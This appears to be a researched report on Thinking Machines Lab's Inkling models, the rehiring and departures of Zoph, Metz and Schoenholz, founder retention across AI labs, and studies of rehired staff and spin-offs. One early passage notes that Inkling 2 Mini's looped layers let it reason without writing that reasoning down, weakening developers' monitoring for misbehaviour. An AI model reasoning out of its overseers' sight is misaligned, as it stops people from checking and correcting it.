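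Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the Intelligence Index. The index had become much harder since July, so this was not a decline from Inkling's 41. Inkling-Small scored only 13 on the new version. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported that the new model matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and would be the best open-weight model from outside China once the company released its weights.

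Part of the gain came from the model writing about four times as many tokens per task as Inkling-Small. The cost rose from $0.20 to $1.18, still far below the $7.77 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model also gave fewer false answers, mainly because it attempted 53% of factual questions instead of 77%. Its accuracy rose only from 32% to 34%.

China's open models were still strong competition. In the company's own table of coding and research benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better than Inkling 2 Small on four of the five tests with scores for both models.

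Inkling 2 Mini followed on 20 November. It has 26.4 billion parameters and fits in about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that the company's researchers used it on a plane, with no internet connection, to build a playable flight simulator.

The model has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times for each token, for 48 steps in all. In the company's tests, a version without these loops cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computing in use to perform as well.

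The company acknowledged that looping has a drawback, because it lets the model reason for longer without writing its reasoning down. Developers often read that reasoning to check for misbehaviour. The drawback is more serious for a model that anyone can run offline, where its developer cannot monitor it.

### Infrastructure or models

The releases are strong evidence against the theory that Chintala's appointment meant a turn from models to infrastructure. Thinking Machines announced five models between May and November, and its July mission statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), lists training "strong models" first among its technical directions. The company had promised frontier models at its 2025 launch and was already planning to release its own models when Zoph left.

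A weaker version of the theory is more plausible. The company worked hard on running models quickly and cheaply, including through streaming software for live conversation and the compact number format in Inkling 2 Mini. Chintala's experience suits that work. But the company publishes its technical announcements under its own name, so they give little evidence of which decisions were his.

### The company without the people who left

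In January it seemed quite possible that Thinking Machines would collapse or be bought. Veeravalli had questioned its long-term viability, and the company had discussed a sale to Meta. By early December, it had neither collapsed nor been bought.

Thinking Machines' models are better evidence of the remaining team's ability than the company's survival is. It had raised $2 billion and Nvidia invested more in March, so it could have lasted a long time without a good product. The models show that the company could do serious post-training without Zoph. It trained Inkling 2 Small with reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and on many of them an automated grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code worked.

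The earlier models are weaker evidence of how the company did without him. Thinking Machines previewed its interaction model only four months after the January departures, so Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz may well have contributed to the research behind it and perhaps behind Inkling. Inkling 2 Small came almost ten months after they left and is probably much more the work of the people who stayed or joined later.

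None of this shows what the three men would have added if they had stayed. With Zoph's experience, the company might have released Inkling months earlier or made it considerably better. But he and Murati disagreed about the company's direction, and that dispute might have slowed its work. The gap between Inkling and the best Chinese models doesn't show whether the departures hurt the company, because other Western open models also trailed the Chinese ones.

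## What OpenAI gained and where the three returning researchers went next

OpenAI got back Zoph, a former head of its post-training team, and put him in charge of selling to businesses. He left after five months. In late August he announced he was joining Google DeepMind, the same week Metz started at Meta. Schoenholz may still be at OpenAI, but nothing public confirms it.

### The job OpenAI gave Zoph

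Zoph reported to Simo, the head of applications, not to OpenAI's head of research. Eight days after Zoph returned, *OpenAI is coming for those sweet enterprise dollars in 2026* (Szkutak, 2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen him to lead its sales to companies and other large organisations. The article cited The Information, which had cited an internal memo.

This was unusual work for a researcher. During Zoph's first period at OpenAI, his team worked on ChatGPT, search, evaluation and teaching models to use tools, according to 机器之心. OpenAI may have thought that someone who had trained its models would be good at adapting them to what businesses wanted, but it has not publicly explained the choice.

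Reports disagree about his title. 机器之心 gives it as vice-president and general manager of enterprise. ChatAI's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a New Platform to Deploy AI Agents Inside Enterprises* also calls him a general manager, so that was probably the formal title. Field calls him "head of enterprise AI sales", which describes the main part of the job.

*Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, Reuters) gives Zoph's OpenAI title as vice-president of research. He held that title before he left in 2024, which may be the period the reporters meant.

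A general manager usually has wider duties than a head of sales, such as setting prices and deciding what to offer. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) describes Zoph's role in similar terms, reporting that it involved contracts, pricing, help with installing the technology and customers' more serious problems. But OpenAI also had a chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. Chief revenue officers normally run sales, and it isn't clear how she and Zoph divided the work.

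Zoph may have overseen sales of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to companies. But Thibault Sottiaux headed the Codex product team, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026).

### The enterprise business under Zoph

OpenAI was losing ground with business customers when Zoph took over. It had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023, more than a year before Anthropic had a comparable product. But by December 2025, Anthropic had an estimated 40% of the enterprise market for large language models, up from 32% in July. TechCrunch took these estimates from Menlo Ventures and pointed out that the firm has invested heavily in Anthropic.

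On 5 February, OpenAI launched Frontier, an enterprise product that lets companies set up and manage AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Zoph had been back for only three weeks, so other people must have done most of the work on Frontier.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) described a manufacturer that used agents to cut a production-planning job from six weeks to one day. That example came from OpenAI's work with customers over the previous few years, so it can't be credited to Zoph either.

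The revenue figures are not much more helpful. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said enterprise customers brought in roughly 40% of its business, and ChatAI reports that she expected about half by the end of the year. After her first 90 days at the company, Dresser put the share at "more than 40%" in *The next phase of enterprise AI* and still expected it to match the consumer share by the end of 2026.

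Enterprise's publicly reported share of revenue had therefore moved little. Enterprise sales may still have been strong, because the share stays flat if consumer revenue grows just as fast. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credits Codex with boosting revenue that quarter. If enterprise customers accounted for 40% of the quarter's revenue, they paid OpenAI about $2.4 billion.

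Codex was growing quickly, with 1.6 million users in early March and 3 million weekly users by the time of Dresser's note. Sottiaux's team probably deserves more credit for this than Zoph does, since programmers often try a tool before their employer signs a contract for it.

No public sales result can be tied to Zoph. Large companies often take months to agree on a contract, so much of the revenue in his first few months would have come from deals that others had started, and his own deals might have produced revenue only after he left. Comparing his team's sales with OpenAI's internal targets for the spring would be a much better test of his performance.

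### Zoph leaves in June and Simo steps down in July

Less than three months after Zoph returned, his boss went on medical leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported on 3 April that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was also changing jobs. He would report directly to Altman and work on special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. The venture had a reported pre-money valuation of $10 billion.

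These changes left Zoph without his direct manager and gave another executive a large project that probably overlapped with Zoph's work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over product strategy during Simo's leave. It is unclear who managed Zoph after that.

Field reported on 19 June that Zoph was leaving, and OpenAI confirmed it. Zoph posted a goodbye message on the company's Slack. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a public reason, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* called his departure "unexplained". On 23 June, WinBuzzer still could not establish who would take over enterprise sales.

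The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which had to find a new leader for one of its main businesses while preparing to go public. It had promised in the preceding months to give up "side quests" and concentrate on its main sources of revenue, such as enterprise and coding.

Axios mentioned the alleged misconduct at Thinking Machines in the same sentence as Zoph's second departure from OpenAI, but no public evidence connects the two. WinBuzzer treats the allegations as background, not as a proven reason for his departure. OpenAI knew about at least the general allegation when it hired him, since Simo addressed it in her staff memo that day.

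Zoph may have left because he missed research, or because Simo's absence changed the job he had accepted. His next job was in research, which fits the first explanation a little better. But he is best known for research, so he might have returned to it whatever his reason for leaving.

Several other senior people on OpenAI's commercial side also left. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's product chief, the head of its Sora video tool and the technology chief for its enterprise business all left on a single day in 2026. Two sales leaders later went to Salesforce within a week of each other, and Lightcap left in August after eight years. Five months is still a short time to stay, but he left a company with so much turnover that his exit is less surprising.

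Simo stepped down on 9 July. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she became a part-time adviser because a chronic illness had worsened severely and her recovery would take longer than expected. OpenAI split her duties three ways. Less than six months after she announced the hires, neither she nor Zoph was helping to run the company day to day.

### Zoph's return to Google

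On 26 August, almost ten weeks after the news of his departure from OpenAI, Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind. Reuters gave his title as vice-president of research. According to 机器之心's summary of his post on X, he recalled starting his AI career in Google Brain's residency programme and said he would work on reinforcement learning and post-training. It is not known whether he already had Google's offer when he left OpenAI.

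凤凰网 quotes Google spokesman Thomas Schoenfelder as saying the company looked forward to Zoph bringing his expertise to the team behind Gemini, its main family of AI models. The Next Web, however, wrote that nobody had named the team he would join.

This work is much closer to his background than running an enterprise business. At Google Brain, he was the first author of *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, which helped found the field of designing neural networks automatically. In this method, one network generates a design for another. The researchers train a network with that design, measure its accuracy, and use the accuracy as a reward to make the first network more likely to generate designs that work well.

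Reinforcement learning in post-training follows the same principle, with answers in place of designs.

Zoph also worked on Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It had 2,048 experts and sent each token to one, so it used fewer than 3 billion parameters at a time. Thinking Machines later used the same general approach for Inkling.

Zoph arrived during a reorganisation of DeepMind. Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as its chief executive earlier in August, and both of Gemini's co-leads had quit that month. Two sources told Reuters that some DeepMind teams were also moving into the main part of Google. The Next Web interpreted Zoph's appointment as an attempt to hold the research side together while DeepMind shifted towards products. That is possible, but post-training Gemini is as much product work as research, and Google may simply have wanted someone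 who had already done the job at OpenAI.

### Metz at Meta

Metz stayed at OpenAI for about seven months. On 24 August, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz had joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, where he would report to Alexandr Wang. One source familiar with the matter confirmed the move to her. An anonymous X account had reported his departure from OpenAI the previous Friday and his arrival at Meta a day later. Fried notes that the account had been right about several other recent moves.

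Metz had considered Meta before he returned to OpenAI in January. He has not publicly explained why he chose OpenAI then or why he later left, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. OpenAI had not commented either. The article counts three moves between labs in eight months, but there were only two, since Metz first left OpenAI in 2024.

Neither article describes what Metz worked on after returning to OpenAI. He was supposed to report to Zoph, but OpenAI announced this before news emerged that Zoph would run the enterprise business. Metz may have helped build products for companies or moved to a research team. His earlier work on training infrastructure and model evaluation would have been useful in either role.

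His pay at OpenAI and Meta is also unknown. Some people on X guessed that Meta's package was worth billions, based only on its past offers to other researchers. If the shares OpenAI granted him in January had a one-year vesting cliff, he would have left without any of them. But OpenAI may have given him better terms, and Meta could have compensated him for any loss.

### Schoenholz

There appears to be no public information about Schoenholz's work since January, and no report that he has left OpenAI. The most reasonable guess is that he was still there in early December 2026, but the evidence is weak. Journalists have mostly written about him alongside Zoph and Metz, and even Metz's exit first became public through an anonymous account. Schoenholz is less well known, so he could have left without anyone reporting it.

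### Whether the hires paid off

Zoph's appointment to run the enterprise business was a failure for OpenAI, though not necessarily through any fault of his. The company had to fill one of its most important commercial jobs again after five months, well before the deadline for its end-of-year revenue goal. The published figures don't rule out that he did the job well, and he lost his manager less than halfway through his time in it.

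The case for hiring all three was stronger in June. Even without Zoph, the hires could have been worthwhile if Metz and Schoenholz had stayed and done important research. Metz's move to Meta weakened that case considerably. It now depends on what Metz finished in seven months at OpenAI and on Schoenholz's work, which is not public.

A good researcher can make a difference in seven months. For example, Thinking Machines spent only two weeks on the last round of reinforcement learning for Inkling-Small. Metz could easily have improved several OpenAI models without any outsider knowing. Zoph may also have advised his old post-training team, although nobody has reported that he did.

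OpenAI also hired Guy in January and Weng in July. The January hires probably did not help persuade Weng to return, since she cited her health and workload, and Zoph had already left OpenAI.

The departures also hurt OpenAI because Zoph and Metz now work for two of its largest competitors, and both know from recent experience how OpenAI operates. Trade-secret law does not stop Zoph from using what he learned about why companies buy AI, or Metz from using the better judgement he developed there about which experiments are worth running.

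How much money OpenAI lost is harder to judge, because none of the three men's pay packages is public. If most of their pay was in shares that vested over several years, OpenAI would have kept much of what it had promised Zoph and Metz, and the disappointing hires would have cost it much less than the original offers might suggest.

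## What the case shows about rehired staff and spin-offs

OpenAI lost two of its three rehired researchers within eight months, and Thinking Machines lost four of its six co-founders within a year and a half of its launch. Writers who follow the industry have drawn three different lessons from moves like these.

Spin-offs from established labs are fragile. Kahn and Goldman argued in January 2026 that neo labs as a group struggle to keep staff. If most of a company's value lies in a few people, a richer company can take that value by hiring them.

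Another possibility is that a spin-off's fragility depends on the company. Siegler wrote in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab* that all the AI research labs except Anthropic seemed to be losing co-founders. Anthropic is also a spin-off from OpenAI, so being a spin-off can't be enough to make a company fall apart.

The third view is that researchers move among all the labs, in what Axios called "musical chairs". On this view, departures are normal at large labs too, and many people who leave come back.

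All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different things. If spin-offs are fragile in general, they should lose founders faster than OpenAI did, and suffer for it. If the individual company matters most, some spin-offs should lose nearly everyone and others almost no one. If researchers just move between labs, large labs should lose people at similar rates, and start-ups should sometimes rehire people who left.

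### How many founders have stayed

Tallies from January 2026 are out of date, mainly because xAI lost its last founders besides Elon Musk in March and Weng left Thinking Machines in July. The table below gives each founder's last known position. Older companies have had longer to lose founders, so the final column gives a yearly loss rate, assuming the same share of the remaining founders left each year. For example, Thinking Machines has 2 of 6 founders left after 1.8 years, and solving (1 − *s*)^1.8 = 2/6 gives a yearly loss *s* of about 46%.

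| Company | Launched | Age in December 2026 | Co-founders | Still there | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 11 years | 11 | 2 | 14% |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Nearly 6 years | 7 | 7 | 0% |
| Character.AI | 2021 | 5 years | 2 | 0 | All left |
| xAI | July 2023 | 3.4 years | 12 | 1 | 52% |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 2.5 years | 3 | 2 | 15% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 1.8 years | 6 | 2 | 46% |

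OpenAI's launch post named 11 people, whom Siegler lists: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, seven "founding members", and Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Altman and Brockman were still at OpenAI in July 2026, according to The Information's organisation chart (Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*). Wojciech Zaremba is a borderline case because OpenAI announced that he was moving to the OpenAI Foundation, which describes itself as a separate non-profit that controls the company. If he is counted, three of the 11 remained, which is a yearly loss of 11%.

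Nearly all of the founders who have left OpenAI had done so by August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of the 11 remained that month, and at most one has left since.

Palazzolo writes in *Anthropic* that all seven of the company's co-founders came from OpenAI. Lists of the seven differ. Contrary Research's profile, for example, includes Benjamin Mann, whom some other lists omit. Mann still had a senior job at Anthropic when the profile was written, and nobody on the usual lists is known to have left.

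Fortune (2026) reported that nine of xAI's 11 founders besides Musk had left by mid-March. The last two left within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

Thinking Machines still has Murati and Schulman. In September, Schulman appeared on *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a podcast with researchers from what its host called "openish companies".

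The spin-offs' departure rates range from zero to more than 50% a year, with OpenAI's in between. That spread favours the view that fragility depends on the company. But the groups are so small that one person's decision can change a rate a great deal. Thinking Machines' rate would be 32% if Weng had stayed, and Safe Superintelligence's 15% reflects a single departure.

A count of founders also doesn't distinguish between reasons for leaving. Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Greg Yang stepped back from xAI because he had Lyme disease. Weng also cited her health. No one has reported that either left because a rival offered more money.

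### What the losses did to the companies

OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world after most of its founders had left. A company can evidently keep most of its staff through such departures. Sherwood News pointed out in autumn 2024 that overall staff turnover at OpenAI was very low even though many senior people had left.

xAI is harder to interpret. SpaceX valued it at $250 billion when it bought the company in February 2026, although several founders had already gone. But Musk controlled both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. In March he said that xAI had not been "built right" and needed rebuilding, and that its coding tools did not work. The Next Web concluded that xAI's problems were organisational, not financial. The founders may have left because the models were disappointing, though, in which case their departures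 were a symptom more than a cause. One of them, Jimmy Ba, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models.

Safe Superintelligence is the closest parallel to Thinking Machines. Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and raised $1 billion for it in 2024. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy the company. Meta then hired Gross, its chief executive, and Sutskever took over his job. (Joshua Gross, who left Thinking Machines for Meta, is a different person.)

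Investors had valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, though it had not released a model by January 2026. Most of them presumably invested because of Sutskever, who stayed. Siegler half-jokingly suggested that Sutskever might be all the company needed. If so, losing its chief executive did less damage than losing Sutskever, its chief scientist, would have. Key-person risk depends on which person leaves, so counting the founders who left doesn't measure it.

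Several smaller spin-offs fared worse. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, and Google hired both founders of Character.AI. All three start-ups survived in some form but stopped competing to build the best general models. In June 2026 Nvidia took on the team behind Essential AI, another start-up from former Google researchers. Axios described this as the expected consolidation of start-ups. These four cases are good evidence that many spin-offs are fragile.

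### The companies nobody counts

Nobody knows how often spin-offs from AI labs fail, because nobody has a complete list of them. *The OpenAI mafia* lists 18 start-ups by OpenAI alumni, but it covers only the major ones. Lists like this make spin-offs look more successful than they are, because a start-up that raised little money and closed after a year is unlikely to appear.

News coverage is also biased in the other direction, because it reports co-founders' departures but rarely mentions those who stay. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and all three were still running it two years later, which attracted very little comment. The table omits Mistral, which would make spin-offs look more durable, and Inflection, Adept and Essential AI, which would make them look less so.

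The six companies above are therefore useful for comparing causes, but they can't establish an average rate of loss. A fair estimate would follow everyone who left an established lab in, say, 2023 to found a company.

### Why Anthropic kept its founders

Anthropic has kept most of its early staff as well as its founders. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later (Jackson, 2025, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). This was the highest rate among the major labs, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at 78%. The rate was 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

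Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI together after disagreements about its direction, so they probably shared a clearer idea of what to build than a group that formed around a fundraising plan. The Next Web reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the other six founders each hold a roughly equal stake. At Thinking Machines, by contrast, the proposed terms gave Murati alone a decisive vote on the board.

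Anthropic's success may explain more than either of these. Its value rose almost without interruption, so anyone who left gave up shares that were likely to be worth far more a year later. But the founders may also have helped the company succeed by staying, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

Timing matters too. Anthropic reached Thinking Machines' current age in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out and nobody was offering AI researchers $200 million. By the time Meta began making such offers in 2025, Anthropic was already worth tens of billions of dollars and had a popular product. Thinking Machines had to keep its staff in that market during its first year. Anthropic's example shows that a spin-off can keep its founders, but it doesn't show that copying Anthropic would have worked for one launched in 2025.

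Its record also faces a test soon, when it lists its shares. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company, then preparing for the listing, was worried about employees putting money ahead of its mission once they became rich. Staff have a strong reason to stay until they can sell their shares. If many leave after the listing, it will show that some had stayed for the money rather than out of loyalty.

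### How many people move between labs

The broadest recent figures come from *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune in August. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information it compiled that month to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and members of technical staff, but not managers or executives, so it would probably have missed Zoph's moves.

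Zeki compared the number of people each lab hired with the number who left:

| Lab | Period | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

These ratios are easy to misread because a fast-growing company hires many people for each one who leaves, even if it loses staff at an ordinary rate. Zeki also found that research and engineering headcount had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Dividing growth by the ratio minus one gives departures as a share of staff at the start of the year, which is about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7).

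This calculation is rough because the growth rates seem to cover several years and the ratios only one, but SignalFire's figures support the same conclusion. Keeping 80% of staff for two years means losing about 11% a year, and keeping 67% means losing about 18%. So OpenAI probably loses researchers two or three times as fast as Anthropic, and growth explains only a little of the difference.

Thinking Machines' departure rate does not look so unusual beside these numbers. Business Insider counted 13 departures from a founding team of 42 by May 2026, about 15 months after the launch. That is about 26% a year, somewhat above the estimates for OpenAI. If the founding team was 30 people, the rate would be 36%. The company stands out much more for the seniority of the people it lost, because its co-founders left nearly twice as fast as the founding team of 42 as a whole.

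Established labs lose very senior people too. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google's AI lab, left in August after 27 years at the company, with three other prominent researchers, to launch a start-up called Discovery Loop. The paper on AlphaFold2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

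DeepMind could still hire two people for each one it lost, and it had Google's money and chips. A start-up that loses four of its six co-founders has far fewer resources to help it recover.

### Who gets people back

The word "circulation" suits the established labs, which have rehired former staff, but not the start-ups. OpenAI rehired Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Weng, Meta rehired Tulloch and Joshua Gross, and Google rehired Zoph. No one who left Thinking Machines is known to have returned.

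Thinking Machines Lab is under two years old, so people who left have had little time to change their minds. It also has less to offer them than a large lab does. A co-founder who left before all her shares vested would probably return on worse terms, because new shares now cost far more than they did at the start.

Albergotti reported in September that Tulloch was leaving Meta, after delaying his exit until it had launched Muse, a family of models and an AI assistant. Tulloch might have been the first founder to return to his start-up, but Albergotti wrote that it was unclear whether he would continue in AI research at all. Start-ups have recruited from the big labs, as Thinking Machines has from Meta, but they haven't regained the founders who left.

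### Noam Shazeer and other returning researchers

Noam Shazeer's career resembles Zoph's, but with much more money involved. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. He left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had built with Daniel De Freitas, and the two founded Character.AI. Google brought both back in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion licensing deal, and Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini. MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026) reported on 18 June that he was leaving for OpenAI.

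The following day, news broke that Zoph was leaving OpenAI. By the end of August, he was going to Google to work on Gemini. In one summer, the two companies had in effect swapped researchers they had each made an effort to rehire.

Shazeer's second period at Google lasted about 22 months. The $2.7 billion Google paid also brought it several other researchers and a licence to Character.AI's technology, and let the start-up buy out its investors. Dividing the full sum by 22 gives roughly $123 million a month, which therefore greatly overstates what Google paid for his time.

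For investors, the main difference from Thinking Machines is that Character.AI's backers made money even though the company lost both founders, because Google struck a deal with the company. Thinking Machines' shareholders got nothing for the three men who went to OpenAI. A spin-off can therefore be fragile as a company without being a bad investment, provided the buyer needs something besides the people.

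Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, was also rehired. He left for Tesla, returned to OpenAI in 2023 and then left again to start an education company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg dates his second exit to 2025, but Sherwood News had already listed him among the departures in autumn 2024. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

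The second stints of these researchers were mostly short: five months for Zoph, seven for Metz, about a year for Karpathy and 22 months for Shazeer. These cases are weak evidence that boomerang hires in AI rarely last, because researchers who leave again get more news coverage than those who stay. Weng and, as far as anyone knows, Schoenholz were still at OpenAI in early December.

### Research on rehired staff

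Findings from other industries are mixed on whether rehired employees perform better than other recruits. *In With the Old?* (Keller, Kehoe, Bidwell and colleagues, 2021) compared about 2,000 returning employees with about 11,000 new hires at a large American healthcare organisation over eight years. The returning employees performed better, particularly in jobs that required a lot of coordination with colleagues.

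*Welcome Back?* (Arnold, Van Iddekinge, Campion and colleagues, 2021), a study of managers at a large American retailer, reported less encouraging results. Rehired managers performed about as well after returning as they had before leaving, while other managers tended to improve more with time in the job. The rehired managers were also more likely to leave than those the company had promoted or hired from outside, often for reasons similar to why they left the first time.

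The two studies are compatible. Returning employees start with an advantage over outside hires because they already know the organisation, but that advantage shrinks as the outside hires learn. Rehiring people also doesn't by itself resolve whatever made them leave.

This last finding may fit Zoph if he left OpenAI both times to pursue research, but he has not explained either departure.

Neither study is easy to apply to AI researchers. Retail managers do not usually have several rival employers bidding for them, and their work changes little in a year. An AI lab's main methods may have changed by the time someone returns, so knowing how the lab used to work is less useful. The higher turnover seems more likely to apply to AI researchers, because they get outside offers so often.

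Research on star employees is closer to this case. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 American investment banks. The performance of analysts who changed banks fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. About 36% of these analysts left their new bank within three years.

*Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), a later study of star analysts by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, found no significant decline in performance among those who moved with teammates or went to a bank with better resources. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz moved together to a company with better resources, so OpenAI had some reason to expect them to do well. But the analysts kept analysing stocks, whereas Zoph switched from leading research to running a sales business. Metz's work at OpenAI would be a better comparison, but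 nothing about it is public.

### Research on employees who found rivals

Employees have long left successful companies to found competitors after disagreements about what to build. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (Klepper, 2007) traces 725 American carmakers, including 145 spin-offs. Spin-offs from the leading companies tended to do best, and many began because managers had rejected an idea or fallen out over how to run the firm. Character.AI and Anthropic fit this pattern. Thinking Machines fits it less clearly, since Murati had no definite product in mind when she began recruiting.

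Klepper's result suggests that former OpenAI staff should make better founders than average, but it is weaker evidence that they can keep a team together. A new AI lab has little more than rented chips, some code and its researchers, whom a rival could hire away within a week. An early car company also needed factories, suppliers and dealers, which a rival could not take over so quickly.

Losing people to a start-up may hurt a company more than losing them to a large rival. Campbell, Ganco, Franco and colleagues (2012), in *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?*, used census records on American law firms. Highly paid employees were less likely than others to leave, but those who did were more likely to join or create a new firm. Their moves to new firms hurt their old firms more than moves to established competitors did. OpenAI's losses to Murati in 2024 should therefore have been the more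 damaging ones. But OpenAI grew rapidly afterwards, and the much smaller Thinking Machines struggled to raise money after losing a few people to OpenAI. The pattern probably differs because size matters more in AI than in law.

The best evidence that young companies depend on particular people comes from studies of premature deaths. People usually leave start-ups for reasons connected with how the company is doing, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, but premature deaths are mostly unrelated to the company's performance. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2013) found that after a founder died, Norwegian firms' sales were about 60% lower on average and employment about 17% lower. *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to American start-ups. It found that losing any member of the founding team,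 even an ordinary early employee, caused a lasting reduction in the company's size, productivity and chance of survival. The effects were largest when a founder died and when the team was small.

These firms were mostly far smaller than Thinking Machines, which had dozens of early employees and $2 billion in the bank. It could hire replacements that a five-person company could not afford, and it already had Chintala on staff, so the effect of each departure should be weaker than in either study. But the effect could also be stronger because Zoph and Metz, unlike a founder who dies, could take what they knew to a competitor.
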